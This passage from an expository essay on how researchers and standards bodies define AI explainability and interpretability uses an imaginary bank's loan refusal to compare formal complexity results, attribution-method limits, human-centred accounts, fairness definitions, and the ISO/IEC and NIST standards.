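| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* facts? | hard (NP-complete) | easy | harder still (Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete) |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | hard (coNP-complete) |
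| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | easy | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

The bank's score shows why weighted sums do so well on the first three questions. The applicant has two points and needs three. To find the smallest change, a program sorts the facts about her by how many points each would add if changed, then changes them one at a time, largest first, until she passes. The same ordering finds the smallest sufficient reason, because the best facts to hold fixed are the ones that would add the most points if changed.

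Decision trees can be hard to explain briefly, even though many people consider them the most readable models. Suppose the bank draws its rule as a tree that tests income, then payments, then the guarantor. The applicant's path is "stable income, missed payments, no guarantor". Those facts guarantee the refusal, but the last two would be enough. Finding the shortest explanation in a large tree may not be easy, even though reading off a path is.

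These results support the common belief that trees and weighted sums are more interpretable than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against weighted sums, because that ranking depends on the question being asked. They also support the belief that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Under a further unproved assumption, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

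Computing time has a weakness as a definition of interpretability, though, because it measures how hard a model is for a computer to analyze, not how hard it is for a person to follow. A weighted sum of 1,000 facts is easy by this standard, even though Lipton would deny that anyone can follow it. Barceló and colleagues describe their results as a comparison between one formal notion of interpretability and what people already believe, and they don't claim to have found the right notion. The measure also describes the worst case. Counting approvals for a weighted sum is hard in general, but there are fast methods if the weights are small whole numbers, as the bank's are, or if an approximate count is enough.

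### What attributions can't tell people

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that sound reassuring. They are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the comparison:

Σ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>j</sub> = *f*(*x*) − average *f*

They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its effect were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods with both properties can fail at the tasks people use them for.

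Suppose a model uses only income, and it gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval when the average over all applicants is 40%. Completeness requires income's attribution to be +10 percentage points, whatever the rest of the model looks like. Earning slightly more might raise or lower her chance of approval, but she can't determine which from the attribution, because it is +10 either way.

The general theorem covers models with many features. It concerns someone who reads an attribution and guesses whether the model behaves in a certain way near the applicant, for example whether more income helps. *Sensitivity* is the chance that the guess is right when the model behaves that way, and *specificity* is the chance that it is right when the model behaves the other way. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading these attributions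 can guarantee a total above 1, because for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both.

The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, or at least take many values, and a class of models rich enough to include typical neural networks. It therefore doesn't apply directly to the bank's three yes/no facts, but the same false inferences are possible there. When the applicant is compared with one who has nothing in their favour, the guarantor's value is 0, even though adding a guarantor would reverse the decision. When all eight combinations are equally likely, income's value is +5/24, even though losing her income wouldn't change the decision for this applicant.

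The worst case may not be typical, so the team also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On simple tables, cruder methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better, but on images no method did much better than chance.

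People do rely on such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly, many times if necessary. For the applicant, that means running the model again with a guarantor added.

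*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to closely correlated features. No ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now refers to the ranking, not the sum, and means that no features are tied. Suppose again that having a guarantor and owning a home nearly always go together. Depending on chance, training might produce a model that uses guarantors or an equally accurate one that uses home ownership. A faithful ranking puts guarantors higher for the first model and home ownership higher for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so if it has no ties, it is unfaithful to one of them.

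### Correct about the model, or about the world?

Most of these results concern whether an explanation describes the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that a correct description still isn't enough for what people want to do with explanations, and that the field went wrong by inventing methods before defining the problems they were meant to solve. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. Its inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important by definition.

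Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard for explanation methods, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the model's prediction target. Many popular methods fail this standard because they mark *suppressor variables* as important. These features are not associated with the target but help the model remove noise from another feature that is.

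A lender could easily have one. Suppose repayment depends on a customer's regular pay, and one-off bonuses have nothing to do with it. The bank's records show total pay and the bonus separately. The best model works out the regular pay:

score = total pay − bonus

The bonus has the same weight as total pay, but with a minus sign. Attribution methods will typically show that a large bonus counted against a customer, which is true of the formula but wrong about who repays. A counterfactual could also mislead her by suggesting that a smaller bonus would have got her the loan. But if her bonus had been $500 smaller, her total pay would also have been $500 lower, and her score would not have changed.

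Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods with this problem, although whether Shapley values have it can depend on how v(S) is defined. Common tests of faithfulness don't detect the problem, because they delete a feature and check whether the model gets worse, and this model does get worse without the bonus.

The argument also applies to inherently interpretable models. The formula "total pay − bonus" is easy to read, but most readers would conclude that the lender disapproves of bonuses. To interpret it correctly, they need to know how total pay and bonus are related in the data, which the formula doesn't show. The same uncertainty could matter in a discrimination case, where a model with a weight on sex may be discriminating or may be using that weight to remove the effect of sex from another feature.

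Some methods have the property under stated conditions. One relates each feature to the model's output separately, so it correctly ignores suppressors in simple examples. Researchers can also test methods on artificial data where they know in advance which features matter.

Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for purposes such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding out what to change in the world, and they don't present it as a complete definition of a correct explanation. If an engineer only wants to know which inputs the lender's formula uses, "the bonus" is the right answer, and a method that left it out would be wrong.

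### Two general frameworks from 2026

Barbiero and colleagues and Zhong both try to bring the field under one framework. They formalise very different things.

The Standard Interpretable Model of Barbiero and colleagues defines when a model is interpretable *for* somebody. That person has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for calculation. The model is interpretable for them if it meets three conditions, which the bank's rule illustrates:

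- The model and the person mean the same thing by each concept. If the applicant thinks a nurse's income is more stable than a gambler's, the model has to rank them the same way.
- The output depends on nothing except those concepts. If all three facts stay the same, changing the capital letters in her name can't change the decision.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the person can handle. A rule with three conditions qualifies, but one with a thousand doesn't.

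Each condition specifies what must stay the same when something else changes. Researchers can therefore calculate how badly a model violates a condition, and either penalise violations during training or design the model so that it can't violate the condition. Barbiero and colleagues used the second condition to test the written reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 gives with its answers. On a scale where 0 means that the answer depends only on the reasoning and 1 is the worst possible violation, Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8, so its next word depended mostly on something other than the reasoning, even if the reasoning sounded plausible.

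The first condition was tested by showing three models pairs of images and checking which image each model treated as redder. The models often disagreed with one another and with the correct answer. Two of the models could change their answer when the images were swapped.

The framework's most ambitious claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is avoidable, but the experiments suggest only that it can be reduced. The team trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the *perplexity* of an ordinary one, meaning that it was far worse at predicting the next word. The versions that came close to the ordinary model had an extra component, a "residual", that carries information the concepts leave out. When the researchers switched off the residual in their best version, its perplexity rose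 to roughly that of the concepts-only model. People can inspect and adjust the part that uses concepts, which is an advantage over an ordinary language model, but much of the accuracy comes from the residual, which they can't read.

The framework also takes its starting conditions as given. Barbiero and colleagues say that different conditions would produce a different theory, just as different postulates produce different geometries, and they don't know whether their three conditions are complete. The definition is formal in the sense that two people who accept the same conditions, vocabulary and limits must reach the same verdict on a model. They can't use the mathematics to resolve a disagreement about whether an ordinary applicant can handle a rule with ten conditions.

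Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) formalises the process that produces an explanation. Its five roles are interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, carrying out any post hoc analysis, and combining the results for a particular audience. Each claim in an explanation comes with a record of its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

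For the bank's statement that the applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor, the record would show that a search suggested adding a guarantor and that rerunning the model confirmed the approval. It should also show whether anyone had checked that she could realistically find one. If nobody had, GFGE marks that as unresolved, which is useful because people may take any counterfactual as practical advice.

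Under this system, Analyst A's imitation rule from the loan example, "Approve if I and P", could also no longer pass as the bank's own rule, because the record would show that an analyst had fitted it to the bank's decisions. But the rule could be wrong and still fit GFGE. Zhong says that fitting the framework doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, faithful, understood or useful.

GFGE defines its key terms informally. Interpretability, for example, is the degree to which an observer can derive "a meaningful understanding". Zhong calls these working definitions, not measurement scales. Zhong classified the methods without help and ran no user study, so nobody knows whether two people would fill in the records the same way.

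### The missing listener

A sufficient reason is the same whether the bank gives it to a judge, a programmer or the applicant. Critics think this is what's wrong with the formal approach, since an explanation is something one person gives another. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) leaves correctness out of its definition of explanation. People commonly accept explanations from one another without a guarantee that they are correct, and judge them by their coherence. If the listener notices a contradiction, the conversation can continue from there. Some formalists concede part of this criticism. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (2020) says that human understanding hasn't been fully modelled.

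Barbiero and colleagues reply that people's needs determine which concepts, limits and conditions to adopt, and that researchers should study those needs by asking and observing people. Once researchers have made these choices, in their view, they can calculate whether a model satisfies them, and a user study would add nothing. Haufe and colleagues also want researchers to find out what information users and other stakeholders need before turning those needs into formal problems. They admit that no formal proof can show that the formal problems capture those needs correctly, and recommend that people from several disciplines agree on the formulation.

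They also argue that listeners are poor judges of correctness. An expert may reject a true explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a false one because it confirms what the expert already believed. This is a good argument against replacing correctness with coherence. A bank's explanation can be coherent but false, and the bank, unlike a friend in conversation, may have no interest in answering follow-up questions.

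The reply is less convincing about how to choose among true explanations. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* covers only one type of explanation, and even then, choosing which of several sufficient reasons to give someone requires further assumptions about what makes one preferable. The applicant's three correct answers are harder to choose between because they answer different questions. A law that requires "an explanation" would have to specify which kind or leave the choice to the bank.

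*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) includes the listener in its definition of an explanation, which is provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of a target group to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. A bank would need to prove that its explanation was true of the model and then test whether it helped people like the applicant. Testing this would take the kind of effort that DARPA's experiments did, and the definition doesn't specify a test of understanding. But it does require the bank to state its goal, which helps to choose among the three answers. A counterfactual suits an applicant who wants a loan soon, and the sufficient reason suits one who wants to challenge the refusal.

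## The view that no single definition can serve every purpose

If a bank must name an audience and a goal before anyone can judge its explanations, each audience and goal may need its own definition. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) attributes the lack of consensus about "explainable" and "interpretable" to several communities having different requirements, although their concerns are broadly compatible. If that is right, further analysis won't produce one definition that suits everybody.

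Some researchers who hold this view accept a general definition but think what satisfies it varies from case to case. Others build the audience or the application into the definition. The philosopher Krishnan proposes that researchers stop treating interpretability as a goal.

### When people can't specify everything they want

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition is so broad that their account of when people need interpretability matters more.

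They point out that many systems work well without explanations. Computers sort letters by postal code and choose which advertisements to show, and aircraft systems help prevent collisions. People can do without an explanation if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if they have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it even though it isn't perfect.

In other cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue, people need explanations because of an *incompleteness* in how they have specified the problem. The imaginary bank can count how many borrowers repay, but it also wants to be fair, and its idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program. It could stop the model from using race or sex and still miss a bias that nobody had thought of. Similarly, gender bias in data got into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software,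 without anyone intending it, and people noticed it only afterwards.

An explanation can help people notice such gaps. An employee who reads that the bank's rule favours people with guarantors may wonder who has one and discover that recent immigrants rarely do.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. The bank may not know which borrowers will default, but it can estimate that one in ten will and plan for that without any explanation. It can't estimate the effect of a bias it hasn't thought of.

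The bias is one of several kinds of gap. Another is that engineers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a third is that a medical system designed to control cholesterol may not account for whether patients will follow the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that different gaps need different kinds of explanation. If they are right, that is a good reason to doubt that one kind can serve every purpose. They suggest testing the hypothesis with fairly cheap experiments in which people do simulated tasks and researchers isolate one factor at a time.

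Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think the search for a shared standard is hopeless. They complain that researchers rely on "you'll know it when you see it", and call for formal notions and a common vocabulary.

### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thinks AI researchers rely too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help others.

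One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are *contrastive*: people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The refused applicant might ask why the bank turned her down when it approved her neighbour, who has also missed payments. The answer is that the neighbour has a guarantor. If she asks why it approved her sister, who has a clean record and no guarantor, the answer is her own missed payments. The correct answer depends on the comparison she is making, even though the model and her application are the same in both cases.

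Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that AI researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, although the two aren't quite the same. If you were refused a loan, "Your neighbour has a guarantor and you don't" would be a contrastive explanation, which states a fact, whereas "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" would be a counterfactual one, which makes a claim about something that didn't happen.

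Explanations are also *selected*. People rarely expect to hear every cause of an event, so they pick one or two, and cognitive biases affect which ones. One influence Miller discusses is how abnormal a cause is. If hardly any of the bank's applicants have a guarantor, a clerk may well tell the applicant only about her missed payments, because they make her case unusual. She would then not know that a guarantor could help.

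Finally, explanations are *social*, in that an explainer decides what to say based on what they think the other person already believes. A clerk who assumes that the applicant knows about her missed payments might talk about guarantors instead. But if the missed payments are in her file by mistake, the clerk has left out what she most needs to hear. She might discover the mistake in a conversation, where she can ask questions, but probably not from a letter.

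Miller adds that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. The bank may have set its threshold because people with the applicant's score default too often, but that explanation is unlikely to satisfy the applicant.

These findings describe how people explain things to one another, which isn't always how a bank should explain a refusal. The clerk's selective answer is natural, but it could still keep the applicant from getting a loan. The finding about contrast is more helpful because it shows why one decision can have several correct explanations.

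Miller still adopts a definition from earlier researchers, in which interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Under this one definition, the same decision can be more interpretable to one observer than to another.

### Understanding depends on the listener

Philosophers of science have traditionally said that an explanation must be true. Páez thinks that nobody can meet this condition for complex black boxes, and that researchers should instead aim for understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map helps people understand the network even though it gets the distances between stations wrong, as long as it shows the right lines, stations and intersections.

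Páez argues that a simple imitation of a black box can likewise be useful if it fits the original well enough, comes with a clear account of its limitations, and makes sense to its intended users. How good the fit has to be depends on the purpose. If Analyst A warned that the imitation of the bank's model, "approve if I and P", ignores guarantors, it might be good enough for a journalist who wants a rough idea of how the bank lends, but it wouldn't be good enough for the applicant.

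Páez's idea of understanding also requires being able to work out what would happen if circumstances changed. Someone who has heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the planet is getting warmer, but they don't understand why if they can't work out, for instance, what a massive volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. Similarly, an applicant who has heard only that a guarantor would have got her the loan can't say what would happen if she also lost her job. To understand the decision, she needs to understand at least part of the model.

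Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 words that researchers often use interchangeably, including "intelligibility", "explicability" and "sensemaking". They then offer a definition in the form of an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical line means "given", as in probability theory, but the terms in this equation can't be assigned numerical values. A system provides information about itself, and a person reasons about that information using what they already know. If this leads to understanding, the system is explainable to that person.

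A small decision tree is explainable to someone who can read one and knows what its features mean. If the tree is too big for people to reason about, a program can do part of the reasoning for them, perhaps by finding a similar case that got a different decision.

Even a small tree can mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical expertise thought the feature at the top of a tree was the most important. The bank could draw its rule as a tree with either income or payments at the top. The two trees would make the same decisions, but customers might get different ideas of what matters most to the bank.

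Under this definition, the bank can't simply call its model explainable, because the formula becomes explainable to the applicant once somebody teaches her the notation, even though the model hasn't changed. Sokol and Flach suggest checking people's understanding by asking them questions, as teachers do. But they don't specify which questions to ask or how many correct answers are enough. Two examiners could therefore disagree about the same person, so the equation doesn't work as a formal definition, though it looks like one.

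### Definitions based on the application

The same person can need different explanations at different times. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a loan applicant who is interested in machine learning. She might ask why the bank made its decision and also how its system works internally, and an answer to one question may be no use for the other. Buchholz wants researchers to specify what they are explaining, to whom and why before they decide how to explain it. Nobody can tell whether a method is suitable until its purpose is specified in enough detail.

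Sheh and Monteath (2026) offer a more practical version of this idea in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, first published in 2018. They want to match the explanations an application requires with those a technique can provide. They classify explanations along three dimensions, each with two main categories.

| Dimension | Category | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Source | *Post hoc rationalisation*: somebody infers the reasons from outside | Analyst A's rule |
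| Source | *Introspective*: the reasons come from the process that made the decision | The bank's own rule |
| Depth | *Attribute*: how the model used the facts | "You also needed a clean record or a guarantor" |
| Depth | *Model*: how the model came to be that way, too | "Past borrowers with two points defaulted too often" |
| Scope | *Justification*: about a particular decision | Why the bank refused this applicant |
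| Scope | *Teaching*: about the model's behaviour more generally | How the bank treats people without a stable income |

Not all of the categories have sharp boundaries. An explanation can be partly introspective, for instance if it uses some information from inside a neural network. Some attribute explanations only identify the facts that mattered, as a saliency map does, while others show how the model used them.

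Different applications need different kinds of explanation. When a service robot does something surprising, Sheh and Monteath think an explanation the user will accept may be better than a true one, as long as it plausibly fits what the robot does. Investigators who want to know why a self-driving car made a mistake need an introspective explanation that also covers how the car's model learned.

This could help software buyers. For example, a hospital could require introspective explanations in a contract, which would rule out any product that explains its model only by imitating it from outside. However, Sheh and Monteath leave developing measurements for their categories to future work, so a buyer and a seller could still disagree about whether a partly introspective product was introspective enough.

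Someone also has to decide what the application is. The bank may regard its refusal letters as customer service, where a plausible explanation is good enough, while the applicant wants to use hers in an appeal. She might not notice the problem, because users may be unable to tell a rationalisation from an introspective explanation, as Sheh and Monteath admit.

### Is interpretability the wrong target?

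Krishnan argued in 2020 that people should focus on what they want interpretability for. In Buchholz's summary, words such as "interpretability" and "transparency" have no precise definitions and hide the real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes Krishnan's complaint that the focus on interpretability limits the available solutions "by characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

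The bank could pursue many of its goals directly. It can compare approval rates to find out whether it treats men and women differently, and check how many borrowers repaid to decide how much to trust the model's predictions. It can also let customers see and correct their records, which would probably be a better way to find the clerk's typing mistake than explaining the model. If methods like these are enough, it hardly matters that nobody can define interpretability.

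The main question is whether people can specify their goals well enough to test for them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language software, accepts that discrimination may be possible to measure and reduce directly. But it says that there is no exact measure of whether a model's behaviour fits common moral values in general, so people such as ethics committee members have to inspect explanations and judge for themselves. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about incompleteness is similar. The bank can easily compare immigrants with other customers once it suspects a problem, but it may not suspect one until somebody reads the rule.

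Krishnan's argument does mean that supporters of interpretability should show that it finds things direct tests miss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* agreed in January 2025 that researchers should compare their methods with the alternatives, and conceded that methods based on interpretability didn't outperform them. It defended these methods partly by arguing that methods that perform about as well as the alternatives could soon become better with further research.

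The argument also works less well when the explanation itself is the goal. Good advice is enough if the applicant only wants a loan, but if the bank owes her a reason for its decision, statistics about other customers can't replace that reason.

### Can a claim of explainability be false?

If every purpose has its own definition, a company could choose whichever one suits it. A bank might say that its model is explainable and, when customers complain that they can't understand its letters, reply that it meant explainable to regulators or to its own engineers. Páez warns that if people call anything that helps them understand a model an "explanation", the word stops having any definite meaning.

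The bank can avoid this problem by stating the audience, the task and the measure in advance. For instance, it might claim that after reading its letter, at least 80% of refused applicants can name a change that would have got them the loan. If a test shows that only 50% can, the claim is false, even if the bank's engineers understand the model perfectly.

Some explanations are bad whoever they are for. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) say in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that what makes a good explanation depends on the goal, the people involved and the context. But they also list seven ways an explanation can be bad, with examples from credit scoring. In one, the explanation mentions "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. Anyone with access to the model can show that this is wrong without asking who the explanation was for. In another, a tool explains the same decision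 twice and names different features as important each time.

Whether other items on the list count as faults depends on who is judging. Martens and colleagues count it as a fault if an explanation reveals the bank's secret income threshold of $3,000, but the applicant would probably find that explanation the most useful one she could get.

A rule that everyone must state their audience, task and measure would itself be a shared standard, but for claims about explanations instead of for the explanations themselves. A diver learns little from the label "water-resistant" on a watch. "Water-resistant to 100 metres" is a claim that could be false, but a diver can use it to compare two watches only if both manufacturers did the same test. Similarly, a bank that can choose its own test of its explanations might just ask customers whether they feel well informed, and its claim could then be true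 and precise but almost worthless.

Most researchers who emphasise differences between purposes still want some shared standard of this kind. Buchholz asks the same questions about every method, and Sheh and Monteath use the same three dimensions for every application. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to state what is incomplete about their problem, what kind of evaluation they did, and which features of the task and method matter. They all allow that a bank and a hospital may need different explanations.

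Researchers also seem to agree roughly on what they are talking about, despite the variety of definitions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles that reported user studies. It compared the definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "explainable AI", and found that "system", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user" were common in all three. But researchers haven't agreed on how much a user has to understand, and Zhang and colleagues still see a need for a unified definition that people can apply in practice.

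### A comparison with fairness

Fairness researchers already use several definitions, many of them formal. Under *demographic parity*, a bank must approve the same share of applicants from each group. Under *equalised odds*, the approval rate must be the same across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who wouldn't. A bank usually can't satisfy both definitions, though each sounds reasonable.

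Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods, and that 60 would repay in the first and 40 in the second. Let *t* be the share of good borrowers the bank approves, and *f* the share of bad ones. Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both neighbourhoods, so the numbers of approvals are:

first neighbourhood: 60*t* + 40*f*

second neighbourhood: 40*t* + 60*f*

Demographic parity requires these two numbers to be equal, which is possible only if *t* = *f*. But then the bank approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so its model is useless. If the bank approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, it satisfies equalised odds but approves 56 people from the first neighbourhood and 44 from the second.

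A bank's claim that its lending is fair can be true under one definition of fairness and false under another. Mathematics can't show which definition is right for lending. But if the bank states its definition, anyone with the data can check the claim, and people who disagree about the definition know exactly what they are choosing between.

Explainability is already in a similar position to some extent. Sufficient reasons, counterfactuals and Shapley values all have formal definitions, and the bank could say which of them it provides. It may be easier to use several definitions of explanation than several of fairness, because the bank can put a sufficient reason and a counterfactual in the same letter but can't approve two different sets of applicants.

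Explainability is difficult to define for every purpose because it depends on whether the listener understands the explanation. A statistician can test a bank's decisions for demographic parity using a list of them, without speaking to customers. But if the bank sends an applicant a letter explaining why it refused her, nobody can tell from the model and the letter alone whether she will understand the reason.

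Research on fairness also shows why each definition is worth making precise, even if there will always be several. If fairness researchers had only said that lending should be "reasonable" to each group, nobody could have proved that two of their aims conflict. Definitions of explainability that rely on "understandable terms" may conflict in ways that nobody has noticed.

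## What the standards bodies have written

Standards bodies try to prevent this kind of confusion by publishing official definitions of technical terms, which companies can use in contracts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, and the US standards agency NIST publishes its own guidance. Four of their documents define explainability, each differently.

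The oldest of the four documents is ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 report on testing AI systems. The others are ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022); NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023); and ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025).

| Document | Explainability | Interpretability |
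|---|---|---|
| TR 29119-11 (2020) | Level of understanding of how the system came up with a given result | Level of understanding of how the underlying technology works |
| 22989 (2022) | Property of being able to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that people can understand them | Not defined |
| NIST's framework (2023) | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | The meaning of the system's output, given its intended purpose |
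| TS 6254 (2025) | Property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | No general definition |

### Opposite meanings

NIST and the 2020 report use the two words in almost opposite ways. Suppose the imaginary bank buys its lending model from a supplier, and the contract requires the model to be interpretable. Under the 2020 report, the supplier would have to help the bank understand how the model works, perhaps by handing over the rule "approve if I and (P or G)". Under NIST's framework, that rule would contribute to explainability. To make the model interpretable, the supplier would have to tell the bank what "refuse" means, for instance that people with the applicant's score have often defaulted and that a loan officer should look at the case.

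The reversal isn't exact, because how the model arrived at a refusal is different from what the refusal means, but it is close enough to cause confusion. NIST associates explainability with how a system made a decision, and interpretability with why. The technology trade association ITI (2022), which adopted ISO's definition, associates explainability with "why". Most of the practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed also used the words more like the 2020 report than like NIST.

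*Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, quotes the definition in 22989 but suggests extending it to cover a system's behaviour as well as its results. TS 6254 covers behaviour, which it defines to include both single decisions and statistical properties of all the decisions a system makes. If the bank refuses recent immigrants twice as often as similar customers, that pattern is part of the system's behaviour, so somebody would have to be able to understand the reasons for it.

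Another difference is that 22989 requires the system itself to *express* the important factors, while TS 6254 lets people comprehend the reasons either by looking at the model or by receiving an explanation. The bank's model returns only "approve" or "refuse", so on a literal reading of 22989 it isn't explainable, however simple its rule is. Under TS 6254 it is explainable to any programmer who can read the rule.

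The same ISO/IEC subcommittee prepared 22989 and TS 6254, three years apart. It copied the definition of "stakeholder" from the earlier document into the later one but wrote a new definition of explainability. A bank that promises to follow "the ISO definition" of explainability therefore has to specify which document it means.

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, uses "explicability" rather than "explainability" in *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023). It treats the two words as interchangeable, but notes that "explainability" isn't commonly accepted in UK English.

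### One umbrella term

TS 6254 is the only one of the four documents devoted to explainability. In its introduction, ISO/IEC says the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency", which it attributes to the number of communities involved. ISO/IEC calls everything explainability in the document, because readers need guidance on complying with rules, whichever label a rule uses. It doesn't try to settle how explainability and interpretability differ.

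According to the document, its concept of explainability is broader than some people's and narrower than others'. The concept includes some methods of analysis and visualisation as well as explanations that a system gives. It excludes transparency and AI literacy, so publishing the bank's rule or teaching customers to read logical notation wouldn't count as explainability on its own. In the document's words, "some circles" call the same concept interpretability.

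Choosing an umbrella term is sensible, but it hasn't ended the confusion. BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced the specification in *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025). It gave the title as *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*, although the specification's text excludes transparency.

TS 6254 is more helpful on "black box", which it splits into two terms. A model is a *closed box* if outsiders can get only its outputs. It is an *opaque box* if it lacks *intrinsic interpretability*, meaning that it doesn't hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Disclosure remedies the first problem but does little for the second. If the bank keeps its four numbers secret, its model is closed but not opaque. Anyone can download Kimi K3's parameters, so it isn't closed, but it is still opaque because, as ISO/IEC notes,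 millions of parameters aren't usually intelligible.

### Rationales and justifications

TS 6254 defines an explanation as the result of expressing a *rationale* or a *justification* in a way that humans can understand. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, and it identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information that is sufficient for choosing the decision, with no assumption about which causes actually affected the system. ISO/IEC's final draft of March 2025 had the same definitions.

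Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a neural network, and the network refuses the applicant because of her postcode. "We refused you because of your postcode" gives her the rationale. "You have missed payments and no guarantor" gives her a justification, because the bank's written lending policy still makes those facts grounds for refusal. Both are easy to understand, so both seem to be explanations, even though the second has nothing to do with how the network reached its decision.

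This depends on what the facts have to be sufficient for, which the definition doesn't specify. If they have to be sufficient for the network to refuse, and not just for a refusal under the bank's policy, the second letter fails if the network approves anyone else with missed payments and no guarantor. But even this stricter reading doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In the earlier example where only customers with guarantors own their homes, "you have missed payments and don't own your home" always goes with a refusal, although the model doesn't use home ownership.

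In some cases, it is reasonable to accept a justification. If a system reports that 8,633 isn't a prime number and adds that it equals 89 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, so it hardly matters how the system found it.

When a network refuses someone a loan, her missed payments may be a legitimate reason, but the network may have approved people in better postcodes who had missed just as many. She can't find this out from the justification. She might spend months looking for a guarantor when the network would have refused her even with one.

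ISO/IEC lists three example uses of explainability: identifying the causes of an incorrect decision, ensuring that a system made a decision for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence in the system. The first two need a rationale. A justification could achieve the third just as well, and might do it better, because the bank can choose the most convincing one. DARPA would have considered misplaced confidence a failure.

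### Comprehension before faithfulness

The choice to allow unfaithful explanations seems deliberate. In its discussion of stakeholders, ISO/IEC contrasts a developer with "an end user applying for a loan". The developer can change the system, so an explanation is more useful if it refers to the system's inner workings. The applicant can't, so an explanation for her should emphasise things she can understand and control. It can therefore "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to those workings.

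TS 6254 is an improvement for the applicant in one way, because DARPA's definition didn't count her as an end user. Part of the advice is also harmless. When several facts influenced a decision, the bank can reasonably mention the guarantor first if that is easiest for her to change. But the advice doesn't distinguish between choosing which true statement to mention first and giving an unfaithful explanation. It also assumes that she wants to change something about herself, when she may want to show that the bank's records are wrong.

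The final draft has an annex on how explanations can mislead people, with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and "excessive persuasion". But the definition of an explanation doesn't require the bank to label its letter as a rationale or a justification. Requiring that label would be a small change, and the applicant would then know whether the letter gave the network's reasons or somebody else's.

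### Stakeholders and taxonomy

The main text of TS 6254 covers ten kinds of stakeholder, including users, developers, companies that provide data or platforms, evaluators, auditors, people affected by a system's decisions, and authorities such as regulators. One person can have several needs. A judge may need to decide whether to use a bail-risk tool at all, and later want to know how reliable its score is in a particular case. A doctor may want an explanation before overruling an unusual diagnosis or when justifying her own actions to a patient.

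ISO/IEC then discusses explainability at each stage of a system's life, from planning to retirement. At the testing stage, it distinguishes checking the explanations from using them to check the system. The bank might do the first by checking whether a letter matches the model, and the second by reading the letters to see whether the model relies on anything it shouldn't.

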